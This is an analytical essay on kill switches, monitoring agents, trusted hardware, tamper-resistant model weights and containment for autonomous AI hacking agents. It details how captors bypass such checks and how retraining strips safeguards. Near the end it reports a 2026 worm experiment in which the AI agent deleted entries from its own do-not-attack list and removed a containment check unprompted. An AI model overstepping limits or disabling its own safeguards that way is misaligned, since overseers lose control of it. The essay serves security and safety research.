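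That is a benefit, but anyone who found a trigger left in place could copy it to his own network and stop the operator's agents there too, just as an administrator could use the number that made Stuxnet quit. The operator could sign each trigger for one named network, but the agent would then have to know which network it was on, and whoever runs the network may be able to fake that.

A captor who controls the machine running the agent can see everything the agent reads. If a trigger stops the agent, he can examine the most recent inputs, restore a copy saved before the shutdown, and filter the trigger out next time. He can also try replaying the trigger to stop the operator's other agents, which works with the random-number backdoor and with any signature that isn't tied to one copy or one occasion.

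The usual protection is to put a copy number and a fresh random number in each signed order, but a check hidden in the weights can't easily use them. The weights normally stay the same while a model runs, so the check can't record which orders it has already accepted. It also can't identify which copy it is in when the copies have identical weights. The agent would have to keep this information in its memory or controlling software, where the captor can change it.

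An insider at the developer could defeat this check as easily as any other, or add a second trigger for his own use. Jia Tan hid a similar backdoor in a project whose code anyone could read. This would presumably be easier in a secret programme where hidden triggers are official policy and few employees know how they work.

### Authorisations that lapse unless renewed

A hidden trigger works only if the operator can get a message to the agent. He could instead design the agent to stop unless it receives one. Before deployment, he would sign a permit that lets copy number i run until time T:

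s = Sign(private key, (i, T)).

The agent checks the permit's signature and its own clock, and shuts down when the permit expires unless one with a later date has arrived. This lets the agent stay silent for weeks, which it couldn't do if it needed a server to answer every hour. An operator who loses track of the agent can stop renewing its permit.

This design needs no stop order, but it requires regular renewals, which are hard to deliver with the limited contact that Ee and colleagues expect. Suppose a mission lasts 26 weeks and each renewal has a 95 percent chance of getting through. With weekly renewals, the agent has about a 26 percent chance of reaching the end of the mission (0.95^26). With two renewals, about 13 weeks apart, the chance rises to about 90 percent, but a runaway agent could keep running for up to three months after the operator decided to stop it.

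Like the hourly permission check, a lapsing permit may stop a runaway agent but not someone who controls the machine, because they can hold the clock at a date before T or delete the check. Getting the time from an outside server would prevent the clock manipulation but requires a working connection, which the agent may not have deep inside a victim's network.

The operator could get more protection by withholding a decryption key instead of a permit, much as in Riordan and Schneier's expiry scheme. The agent would keep its weights encrypted on disk, erase the key from memory at the end of each period, and wait for the operator to send it again. Someone who found the agent after its authorisation lapsed would have an unreadable file, and deleting the date check wouldn't help unless they had recorded an earlier delivery of the key. But a captor who controlled the machine while the agent was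 running could keep the decrypted weights.

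## Self-destruction when an agent detects tampering

Stop orders and renewed permits both depend on a message getting through. An agent that detected its own capture and destroyed itself would not need one. Ee and colleagues propose such a mechanism, but it is untested. The closest precedent is Flame, a spying toolkit whose operators tried to erase it from their victims' computers by command in 2012.

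### What Flame's removal command erased

Flame copied documents, captured passwords and recorded sound around infected computers, mostly in the Middle East. Kaspersky and other research groups disclosed it at the end of May 2012, and within days some of its control servers sent out a removal program. According to Symantec's findings, reported in The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012), the program deleted more than 160 files and four folders, then overwrote the disk with random characters to leave no traces. Flame already had a removal routine, and Symantec didn't know why the operators used a new one.

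The operators had prepared the removal before the public knew about Flame. Kaspersky's *Full Analysis of Flame's Command & Control servers* describes a server file that the operators altered on 14 May. Whenever an infected machine connected and no other update was waiting, the server sent it the removal program. According to *Coders Behind the Flame Malware Left Incriminating Clues on Control Servers*, Costin Raiu of Kaspersky thought his team might have alerted the operators around 12 May, when it connected an infected test machine to the internet and the machine contacted their servers. But the removal program is dated 9 May. If that date is genuine, the operators were preparing the removal before Raiu's test, but Flame's developers falsified the dates on most of its files.

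Researchers kept their copies of Flame because the command never reached the samples they had already collected, which they could store on machines with no connection to Flame's servers. Symantec even caught the removal program on a honeypot, a computer it had infected on purpose and left running to receive commands. Other infected machines received the program only if they contacted a server that the operators still controlled, and researchers had taken over many of the servers' addresses. *Attackers try to wipe Flame virus from infected computers* (Alpert, 2012) reported that it was unclear how many machines the operators had cleaned.

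The removal program also helped the researchers. *Flame 2.0* (Guerrero-Saade and Cutler, 2019) points out that the program had to list Flame's parts in order to delete them, so anyone who caught it had a full list of files and folders to look for. The list left out miniFlame, a smaller spying tool from the same makers that could run with or without Flame, and Kaspersky found that the program did not remove it.

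The operators did no better at cleaning their servers. One script was supposed to delete itself after wiping the logs, but its developers had typed the wrong file name, so it remained on the server. Another clean-up task never ran because it pointed to the wrong folder. The operators also locked themselves out of one server and left stolen files on it. Vikram Thakur of Symantec said the operators had been very careful about wiping data but "missed a good amount" (Lemos, 2012, *Flamer Malware Spied on Middle East for More Than Five Years*).

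Encryption worked better than deletion. The servers encrypted each stolen file so that only the operators' private key could decrypt it, and the operators did not keep that key on the server. Kaspersky had a complete copy of the server's files but could not read what Flame had stolen.

Flame's developers seem to have drawn the same lesson. Guerrero-Saade and Cutler found new versions of Flame from February and March 2014, almost two years after its supposed end. These encrypted their modules with AES-256, a strong standard cipher, instead of the simple cipher that researchers could undo in the old version. The operators supplied the key each time they started the program. The modules' contents were still unknown in 2019. APT31 protected Jian in the same way, and both tools are vulnerable to someone watching the machine.

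### A monitoring agent that can destroy the controller

Flame's operators decided when to erase it. Ee and colleagues expect a HACCA's operator to be out of contact, so they would leave this decision to the agent. A monitoring agent would travel with the controller, the program that plans and runs the intrusion, and check it for tampering. They want the checks to catch both sabotage, which makes the controller worse at its task, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else.

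The monitoring agent could look for tampering in several ways:

- It could hash the controller's program and weights and compare the results with fingerprints that the operator signed before deployment.
- It could give the controller test tasks and treat an unexplained change in performance as a warning.
- It could look for unusual use of computing power.
- It could inspect the controller's long-term memory, where an adversary might plant false records or new goals.

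Hashing suits the program and the weights, which should stay the same throughout a mission. But a machine that reads two gigabytes a second would need almost seven minutes to hash the 810-gigabyte model from the earlier example, and the result would cover only the file on disk, not the copy in working memory. Hashing is even less useful for the agent's long-term memory, which changes with almost every step, so the monitoring agent has to judge whether a change makes sense, and it will sometimes be wrong.

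Ee and colleagues suggest keeping the monitoring agent and the controller as separate as possible, so that an adversary would have to compromise two different systems. The monitoring agent would have its own weights and running environment, share no memory with the controller, and have read-only access to the controller's outputs. It would also have a simpler model, fewer tools and a narrower task, which would give an adversary fewer openings. It would have higher privileges than the controller, so that it could start an automatic self-destruct sequence even if the controller resisted.

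The paper acknowledges that, of these design choices, "none provide robust guarantees". It also describes the arrangement as a weaker version of AI control, a set of methods developed by Redwood Research, and later AISI, for getting useful work from a model that may be untrustworthy. In AI control, a trusted model can pass suspicious cases to a person for a final check, but a monitoring agent inside a victim's network has no one to pass them to.

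Separate weights would not fully protect the monitoring agent from prompt injection either. If the controller reads a hostile web page and quotes it in its output, the monitoring agent reads the same words. An adversary who takes over the monitoring agent controls the most privileged part of the system. He could use it to destroy the agent whenever he chose, or make it report no problems while he alters the controller.

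Ee and colleagues want automated shutdown mechanisms to "err on the side of termination". They accept that operations will fail more often as a result, because they think capture or loss of control would be far worse than a failed mission. This bias makes the self-destruct sequence easier for others to trigger. A defender who learned which signs the monitoring agent treats as tampering could fake them on every computer he runs.

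### A captor can copy the agent before it reacts

The main weakness of self-destruction is that the monitoring agent can act only while the machine is running it. Many servers are virtual machines, simulated computers that their owner can pause and copy from outside with ordinary management software. A captor who does this gets everything on the disk and in working memory. The monitoring agent can't respond while it is paused, and it may not detect the pause afterwards if the captor also controls the clock. Its privileges are higher than the controller's, but this doesn't help, because whoever owns the machine has more control over it than either program.

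Self-destruction removes only the copy that runs it, so a captor who has saved another copy can restore the agent every time it destroys itself and learn more about what triggers the sequence.

Self-destruction has a better chance against people who don't know what they have found. An administrator who notices a slow server may log in and investigate, which gives the monitoring agent time to act. The agent would need to work quickly, but overwriting 810 gigabytes of weights at two gigabytes a second takes almost seven minutes. The operator could instead keep the weights encrypted on disk, as in the scheme with a renewable key, and have the agent erase the key and the unlocked weights from working memory. Erasing a key takes a tiny fraction of a second. The administrator might then find evidence of an intrusion but no usable model.

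### False alarms and surviving copies

Two calculations show how reliable the mechanism would have to be. Both assume that the outcome of one check or capture does not affect the others.

Suppose the monitoring agent makes n checks, and each has a probability p of mistaking normal operation for tampering. The chance that it destroys an agent nobody has touched is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With hourly checks, n is 720 in a 30-day month and 4,368 in a 26-week mission.

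| False-alarm rate per check | Agents lost in a month | Agents lost in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 99% |

Even at one false alarm per 1,000 checks, an operator with 1,000 agents would lose about 513 of them in the first month. If captors seized ten agents in that month, false alarms would outnumber genuine ones by about 50 to 1. A monitoring agent that checks only hashes could meet the strictest standard in the table, because an unchanged file always gives the same hash. Meeting that standard would be much harder for an agent that judges whether another model is behaving strangely, and a bias towards termination raises its false-alarm rate further.

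Now suppose self-destruction works with probability r each time an adversary captures a copy. If he captures m copies, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − r^m.

If r is 99 percent and m is 100, the captor's chance of success is about 63 percent. If r is 99.9 percent, it is still almost 10 percent. To keep it below 1 percent, self-destruction would have to work about 99.99 percent of the time. The risk is especially high for an agent that copies itself, because the captor needs only one success and every new copy gives him another chance.

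Neither set of events would really be independent. A single antivirus update might look like tampering to hundreds of agents at once, so the operator could lose a large part of his fleet in an afternoon. Captures are probably linked more closely still. A captor who learns how to pause and copy one agent can do the same to the next 99, so 63 percent is probably far too low for a skilled adversary.

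### What trusted hardware adds

Trusted hardware offers a possible answer to the captor who pauses the machine and copies everything. Its protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE, and modern versions can cover a whole virtual machine or the graphics processor on which a model runs. The processor encrypts the area's contents before writing them to the memory chips, so a copy of that memory should be unreadable. An operator could use a TEE to protect a model in the following way:

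1. He encrypts the weights and keeps the key on his own server.
2. The agent starts inside a TEE on the remote machine, and the processor hashes the software it has loaded.
3. The operator's server sends a fresh random number. The processor signs this number and the hash with its attestation key.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the genuine agent.
5. If both are correct, the server sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this TEE can read it.
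6. The agent decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

A captor who deletes the agent's checks changes the hash, so the server does not send him the key. This is a large improvement on a monitoring agent, which has to detect tampering from inside a machine that the captor controls. The server is outside his control and decides using evidence that he should be unable to forge. However, the agent has to contact the server at least when it starts.

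Ee and colleagues recommend this kind of protection, which the industry calls confidential computing, for the secure facilities where developers build HACCAs, but they don't suggest that a HACCA could rely on it inside a victim's network. *TEE.fail*, from researchers at Georgia Tech and elsewhere, explains that TEEs are meant for people who use remote computers they don't control. The operator of a hacking tool is in the same position, but the protection depends on hardware that somebody else can open.

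### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. The attacker places a device between the server's processor and its memory, as SecurityWeek reported. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The researchers built theirs from off-the-shelf parts for less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and could inspect all memory traffic in a server with DDR5, the current generation of memory.

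They extracted secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's TEEs. In some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With such keys they could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, so that AI workloads ran without a TEE while still passing attestation. Two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier. They also used a device attached to the memory, and they broke TEEs on servers with older DDR4 memory.

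Attestation keys matter most for a captured agent. A captor who has one can sign a false statement that the genuine agent is running inside a TEE. The operator's server would then send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected machine. The captor wouldn't need to extract the attestation key from the machine where he found the agent. He could buy a server of the right kind, attack it in his own laboratory, and use its attestation key to answer the operator's server.

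The operator could reduce this risk by accepting attestation only from processors he had registered in advance. That is practical in his own data centre, where he also controls physical access to the machines. An agent that moves through an unfamiliar network could not use such a list, because the operator doesn't know which computers it will reach.

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Both companies consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their TEEs' protections. That position is reasonable for a cloud company with guarded buildings, where an attacker would have to get past the staff and fit a device inside a server, but it doesn't help an operator whose adversary owns the server.

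### Why victims' machines seldom help

Most victims' computers would not offer an operator this protection even if TEEs had no flaws. The newer TEEs that can hold a whole virtual machine are built into server processors, and Intel has dropped SGX, its older, smaller TEE, from recent desktop and laptop processors. Industrial controllers usually have nothing comparable. A large model would also need a graphics processor with its own protected mode, which few organisations outside the AI and cloud industries own.

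If a machine has the hardware, its administrator usually decides whether to turn it on and which programs may use it. An intruder might gain enough control to change these settings, but doing so could require a restart and attract attention. The agent would also have to send attestation evidence to its operator's server, and that connection could reveal the intrusion.

Rented cloud servers are the best case for the operator. The victim controls the software on such a server but has no physical access to the hardware, so a trusted execution environment (TEE) might keep the victim from reading an agent's weights. But the cloud company has physical access and could cooperate with the victim or a government. It can also switch the server off, which would stop the agent without giving anyone the weights.

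### What nuclear weapons' locks can do

Permissive action links are locks that keep unauthorised people from arming American nuclear weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for weapons assigned to NATO forces, some of which were held by allied troops. These weapons posed a problem similar to that of a hacking tool, because they might spend years far from home, where somebody could seize them. They had to work on a valid order and be useless to anyone without one.

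Early code locks on nuclear weapons were little more than combination locks. Later ones disable the weapon after a limited number of wrong codes. Some weapons also have a separate command that lets their guards wreck essential parts without causing a nuclear explosion. Public accounts also describe protective systems that sense an attempt to break in. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well these protections would withstand a well-equipped thief.

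The limit on wrong codes is the clearest example of a safeguard that works in a weapon but fails in software, because software can be copied. Suppose a weapon has a six-digit code and disables itself after ten wrong guesses. A thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code before the weapon locks him out. If he had captured a program with the same rule, he could save a copy, make nine guesses, restore the copy to reset the count, and repeat until he had tried all million codes.

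Physical sensors also have an advantage because a weapon can carry its own power supply and enclose them in a casing, where they can react before a thief reaches the parts they protect. A program has only the clock and readings that the machine running it supplies, and the captor may control both.

Self-destruction also works better for a physical object than for software. A thief with a wrecked nuclear weapon still has its nuclear material, but needs rare skills and equipment to turn that into a working bomb. Someone with a surviving copy of an agent can make a thousand more in a day.

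Computing has an equivalent of these locks. Banks and certificate companies keep important keys in hardware security modules, and the strongest ones have a casing that detects drilling or cutting and immediately erases the keys. An operator could use one to guard his signing key at home. To protect an agent the same way, he would have to get a tamper-sensing box into the victim's building, and it would have to be powerful enough to run the agent's model inside it.

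## Experiments on making model weights resist modification

An operator who can't enclose a model in tamper-proof hardware could try to build the fail-safe into the model's weights, since an adversary who captures the tool can discard the software around them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise notes that once people can download an open-weight model, its developer can't restrict who uses it or control its inputs and outputs.

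A captor can also change the weights by retraining the model, which researchers call fine-tuning. In each step of retraining, the model works through a small batch of examples, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's answers. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of retraining can remove the refusals.

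Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that withstand changes to a model's weights for longer. They mostly want to protect models that companies publish, but someone who captures a self-contained agent can modify its weights much as someone who downloads a model can.

No such lock can be perfect, because an adversary with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating a safe. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the buyer can decide whether that is long enough. A claim about a model's lock should likewise state which kinds of attack it withstood and for how many steps.

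### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "self-destructing model" in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a model that would be good at other tasks but no better a starting point for one harmful task than a network with random weights. An adversary would then gain nothing by stealing it for that task. The name is somewhat misleading, since the model doesn't erase itself or lose its general abilities.

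They measured this by retraining both networks on the same n examples of the harmful task:

advantage = best accuracy from the protected model − best accuracy from the random network.

The lock works if the advantage is zero or less.

To make the weights resist modification, the researchers simulated the attack during training. In each of 50,000 rounds, a simulated adversary retrained the model for the harmful task. The training program then adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would produce worse answers, while keeping the model good at the task the researchers wanted to preserve.

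The experiment used BERT-tiny, a language model with only about 4 million weights, and a collection of professional biographies. The harmful task was to identify a person's gender, and the task to preserve was to identify their profession. Henderson and colleagues replaced the pronouns in the biographies with "they" and "their" because a network starting from random weights could otherwise learn to identify gender with over 90 percent accuracy from ten examples.

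After up to 1,000 steps of retraining, the protected model did about as badly on the harmful task as a random network, although the rehearsed attacks had lasted only 16 steps. The test adversary could try 50 combinations of training settings and keep the best. The result was good, but the model was tiny and only sorted text into categories. The method also requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and have examples of it.

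### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They called their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It begins with an ordinary safeguard that scrambles how the model processes text on a dangerous subject. The second stage makes that safeguard harder to remove, by searching for weights θ that minimise

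λ₁ · E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ).

In this formula, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated adversary has retrained them, and E is the average over many such adversaries. T is a penalty on the attacked model, and it is lowest when the model rates every possible next word in a dangerous text as equally likely. R is a penalty on the model before any attack, and it rises if the model gets worse at harmless text or starts to process it differently. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

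The choice of T made a large difference. Henderson and colleagues maximised the adversary's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the simulated adversary did badly in its first few steps and then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty instead of error blocked its progress for the whole attack.

The researchers trained the model for 750 rounds, with simulated attacks of up to 64 steps. They then tested the biology version with 26 retraining attacks and the chemistry and cybersecurity versions with 24 each, mostly at 500 steps. They measured the results with WMDP, a multiple-choice quiz on expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent on average.

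| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no lock | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR before any attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR after attacks, on average | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Best other method after attacks, on average | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| General knowledge with no lock | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge with TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

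TAR resisted modification far better than the other methods, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 points on average. The developers could recover some general knowledge by accepting weaker resistance. When they reduced λ₁ from 4 to 1 in biology, the general knowledge score rose to 62.5 percent, but the score after attacks also rose, to 39.9 percent.

TAR comes closer to self-destruction than Henderson and colleagues' method did, because when the lock held, the attacked model's general knowledge was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem, but it is a small one for a captor who can go back to an unmodified copy. It could be a bigger problem for honest users, who might spoil their model by retraining it on data that happens to include forbidden material. Retraining on harmless economics texts did work, raising economics scores by 5 points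 and the biology quiz score by only 2.

### The durability tests

The first version of the TAR paper claimed that the lock resisted up to 5,000 steps of retraining and reported tests against 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues retested the published biology models, at first with the developers' own code. They ran three of the original attacks, each 1,000 steps long, five times each, with the training examples in a different random order each time. In its best run, each attack raised the model's score on the biology quiz to over 60 percent, close to that of the model with no lock. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45 percent.

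A captor can repeat an attack and use the quiz to check which run worked. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of working, five attempts give him an 83 percent chance of at least one success.

Small changes to the training settings made the attack work consistently. TAR's developers also already knew that a common kind of retraining that needs fewer computing resources largely broke the lock, but it accounted for only 2 of the 28 attacks, so it barely affected the average. Captors will use whichever attack works best, so the worst result is a better guide than the average.

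Qi and colleagues also found that the knowledge was still in the model. When they retrained TAR on the harmless text that its developers had used to preserve its general abilities, its biology score largely recovered, and harmless text couldn't have restored knowledge that had been removed. They saw the same with RepNoise, a similar safeguard applied to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues undid much of the protection with 100 harmless ones.

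Even without retraining, the first TAR biology model scored above 45 percent when the questions came in the usual chat format. A revised model fixed this flaw, but it often gave nonsensical answers to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its score on school mathematics problems also fell from 74.4 percent to 4.8 percent, and its score on programming problems fell from 54.7 percent to 21.1 percent, a loss that the operator of a hacking tool could hardly accept.

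TAR's developers accepted much of the criticism. In a later version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues explain that the flaw with the chat format arose because dangerous biology text had got into the supposedly harmless training data. They also found a software fault that had limited the random orders in their tests to ones the model had already faced in training. After fixing it, they saw the same variation at 1,000 steps as Qi and colleagues. They maintain that the lock holds for 500 steps against nearly all of their attacks, whatever the order, and they now claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. They also repaired a known weakness to one type of attack, which had restored the biology score to 58.7 percent. Adding a short version of that attack to the training brought the score down to 29.7 percent.

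RepNoise's developers had themselves acknowledged that some training settings could defeat their protection. Qi and colleagues don't rule out better versions of either method, and they think the existing versions may still make an adversary's work harder in some cases. That seems fair, but an operator has to plan for an adversary who has read the same papers and can adapt his attack.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

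A model can't recover knowledge it never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch without documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers first used a program to flag documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. It flagged about 8 percent of the main training documents. The strictest version of the filter dropped every flagged document. For the last part of training, a milder version passed flagged documents to a small language model, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training, and the models trained on filtered data did as well on subjects outside biology as a model trained on unfiltered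 data.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on scientific text about the missing subjects for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at that point, and they lasted more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards. This is the best evidence so far that weights can resist modification, because the filtered models passed the test that TAR and RepNoise failed.

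O'Brien and colleagues also found that someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46 percent on the quiz's biology questions, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. That shortcut makes the 45 percent that Qi and colleagues got from the first TAR model look less alarming, but it doesn't explain the scores above 60 percent.

However, when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as an unfiltered model did. Adding a lock called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences resisted an adversary who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text could also read it without the model's help. That is somewhat reassuring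 in biology, but less so in hacking, because a captor wants a hacking agent mainly for the work it can do.

The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and the Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at roughly $200. At that speed, the 500 steps that TAR's developers now claim it can withstand would take about an hour, or perhaps a few hours with larger batches. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps, so nobody knows how much longer their models would have resisted modification.

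Larger models cost more to retrain, but probably not enough to stop a state. The cost of each step grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the same 10,000 steps on a model 100 times as large would cost about $20,000, a trivial sum for an intelligence agency. A larger model may need more steps, but according to the forum post, nobody seems to have studied rigorously how many more. If the number rises steeply with size, filtering might protect a large model for a long time.

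### Results from 2026

*TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026), the most extensive comparison so far, supports Qi and colleagues' conclusion about locks that developers add after the main training. It reports tests of 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Each test included a search for the training settings that worked best against that model. Most of the defences failed. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which retrains a model to go along with prompts designed to get past its refusals. These results are less informative about filtering, which works at an earlier stage.

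*TamperTest* tries to make the tests more realistic by monitoring a model throughout an attack, whereas most earlier tests measured it only at the start and end. This matters for locks like TAR because a captor can stop retraining at any point. A model that is useless after 500 steps may have been unlocked and still capable after 200.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining is too narrow a goal. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can change its prompts or interfere with its internal calculations as it runs, and both require far fewer resources than retraining. The study covers three models, including a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a self-destructive defence. The criticism also applies to TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues designed only to resist retraining.

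*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) continues the work on simulated attacks by making them larger. This is a reasonable direction because TAR's lock lasted longer as its developers lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64. But a defender needs enough compute to run thousands of simulated attacks, while a captor needs only enough for the attacks he carries out.

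### Whether the results apply to hacking

Of these locks, only TAR has published results for cybersecurity, and they come from a quiz, which doesn't reliably show whether a model can break into a computer. The model with no lock scored only 46.4 percent, so it didn't have much knowledge to lose. Qi and colleagues retested only the biology versions of TAR. The cybersecurity version uses the same method, so it probably has the same weaknesses, but nobody has shown this.

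Filtering is harder to extend to cybersecurity. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that it fails there because the danger comes mainly from general reasoning and the ability to write code. In many attacks, the attacker studies a system, works out where it might be weak, and builds something new instead of recalling a published exploit. An agent can also look up what it needs while it works.

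This is an argument, not an experiment, and Zhuo and colleagues use it to support building offensive agents, but it is persuasive. A developer could remove every published exploit from the training data and still have a model that can analyze programs well enough to find their bugs. Preventing that would require removing much of the model's programming knowledge, which would also make it useless for most of its ordinary work.

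Biology and chemistry depend more on specialised facts than hacking does, and a developer can find those facts in a limited set of documents and leave them out of the training data. A wrong answer in those subjects may also waste weeks of laboratory work. A hacking agent can often try something, read the error message and try again within seconds, so it can make up for gaps in its knowledge. Filtering has succeeded in biology and might therefore work in chemistry, but it probably won't work for hacking in general. It is more likely to work for narrow technical knowledge, such as how a rare industrial controller operates.

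### The operator needs the ability that the lock removes

Most of these methods remove an ability for every user, which suits a company that wants to publish a model without publishing a weapon. But the operator of a hacking tool needs its model to be good at hacking. An adversary who captures the tool therefore gets a model that already has that ability, and only has to give it a new target, not retrain it.

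The operator needs a model that can hack but refuses to do so without his authorisation, even after retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues tried something close to this with a second version of TAR, meant to make ordinary refusals survive retraining. After five kinds of retraining attack, prompts designed to get past the refusals succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the standard model. The TAR model was also worse at conversation. This small improvement is more relevant to the operator's prospects than TAR's much better quiz scores.

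A password wouldn't reliably stop an adversary who captures the tool. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to train a model to do well only when the prompt contains a password, but the ability stays in the weights, and modest retraining can often bring it out without the password.

An operator could still use these methods to limit what he loses. An agent for stealing documents doesn't need to know how to damage a power station, so he could leave that material out of its training. Someone who captured the agent could then use it to steal documents, but would have to train it further to use it for sabotage. However, filtering works only if the operator trains the model from scratch, which few can afford to do for a large one. The locks he could add to an existing model have failed most of the tests. A lock against retraining could also interfere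 with his own updates to the agent, so he would need to keep an unlocked copy at home.

An operator could also keep specialist knowledge out of the weights and supply it when the agent needs it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies hosting their own models could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. An operator could keep his exploits and his notes on unusual equipment in a similar database. Someone who found a dormant copy of the agent wouldn't get them, but a captor who controlled the machine could record whatever the operator sent. Either captor could also give the model his own notes.

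## Containment in the 2026 AI worm study and the laboratories' test failures

An adversary who has a model's weights can keep retraining them until a built-in lock fails. Containment instead puts the limits outside the agent, on equipment it shouldn't be able to change. AI companies depend on containment when they test hacking agents, because they switch off other safeguards to find out what the agents can do. In 2026, university researchers kept a self-spreading agent inside its test network through 15 runs of a week each. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

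### The worm experiment

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could drive a worm that works out a new attack for each machine it encounters. WannaCry carried a fixed exploit, so patching one flaw was enough to stop it. A worm that can look for any weakness would be much harder to stop by patching. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built such a worm and released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines.

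The network imitated a company's, with Linux servers, Windows machines and small devices such as a printer and a camera. Every machine had at least one weakness, which the researchers put there. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. The researchers don't name the model, and they didn't retrain it. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with nobody directing the worm.

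On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and launched working copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The paper reports that the worm broke into 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70 percent. The higher figure seems to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses.

Only 44 percent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but when one copy of the worm failed, others tried again. The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to answer hundreds of queries for each target.

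The conditions favoured the worm because no security software was running and every machine could reach every other. In the main experiments, the model ran on graphics processors the researchers supplied, not on ones the worm had captured. In a separate test, they gave the worm administrator passwords for five machines with graphics processors, and it set up its own model in 22 of 32 attempts. The experiments therefore show that each step can work, but not that the worm could keep itself going for a week on captured hardware.

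Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines, using public information supplied while it ran. This supports the argument of Zhuo and colleagues that filtering a model's training data won't keep it from hacking.

### Why the researchers put the controls outside the worm's reach

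The worm tried to become administrator of every machine it reached, and an administrator can change any program on the machine, including a safeguard. The worm's code contained a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack. Guan and colleagues saw the worm, at various points, find this list and delete the address it was about to target.

Another safeguard checked that each new copy was running inside a virtual machine. A fault in the check made copies on two operating systems shut down immediately. Several times, the copy that had launched them read the error message, removed the check and tried again successfully, without being told to do so.

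Guan and colleagues concluded that a kill switch, firewall or monitoring program inside the agent's own machine can't serve as a security boundary. They require everything that enforces containment to run at a higher privilege level than the agent. In their laboratory, that level was the host, the physical server whose hypervisor software creates the virtual machines and controls what they can reach. An administrator inside a virtual machine has no rights over the host. To interfere with the controls, the worm would have had to break out of its virtual machine, probably by exploiting an unknown flaw in heavily tested software.

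| Layer | What it does | What it leaves to other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Host firewall | Blocks traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule allows it | Web requests, which it sends to the proxy |
| Proxy | Answers web requests from files saved before the experiment, so that the worm appears to have internet access | All other traffic |
| Server isolation | Stops the laboratory's own servers, including the proxy, from connecting to the internet | Traffic between virtual machines |
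| Containment Attestation Service | Gives each copy of the worm permission to start only inside the test network | Deliberate misuse, since anyone with the code can delete the check |

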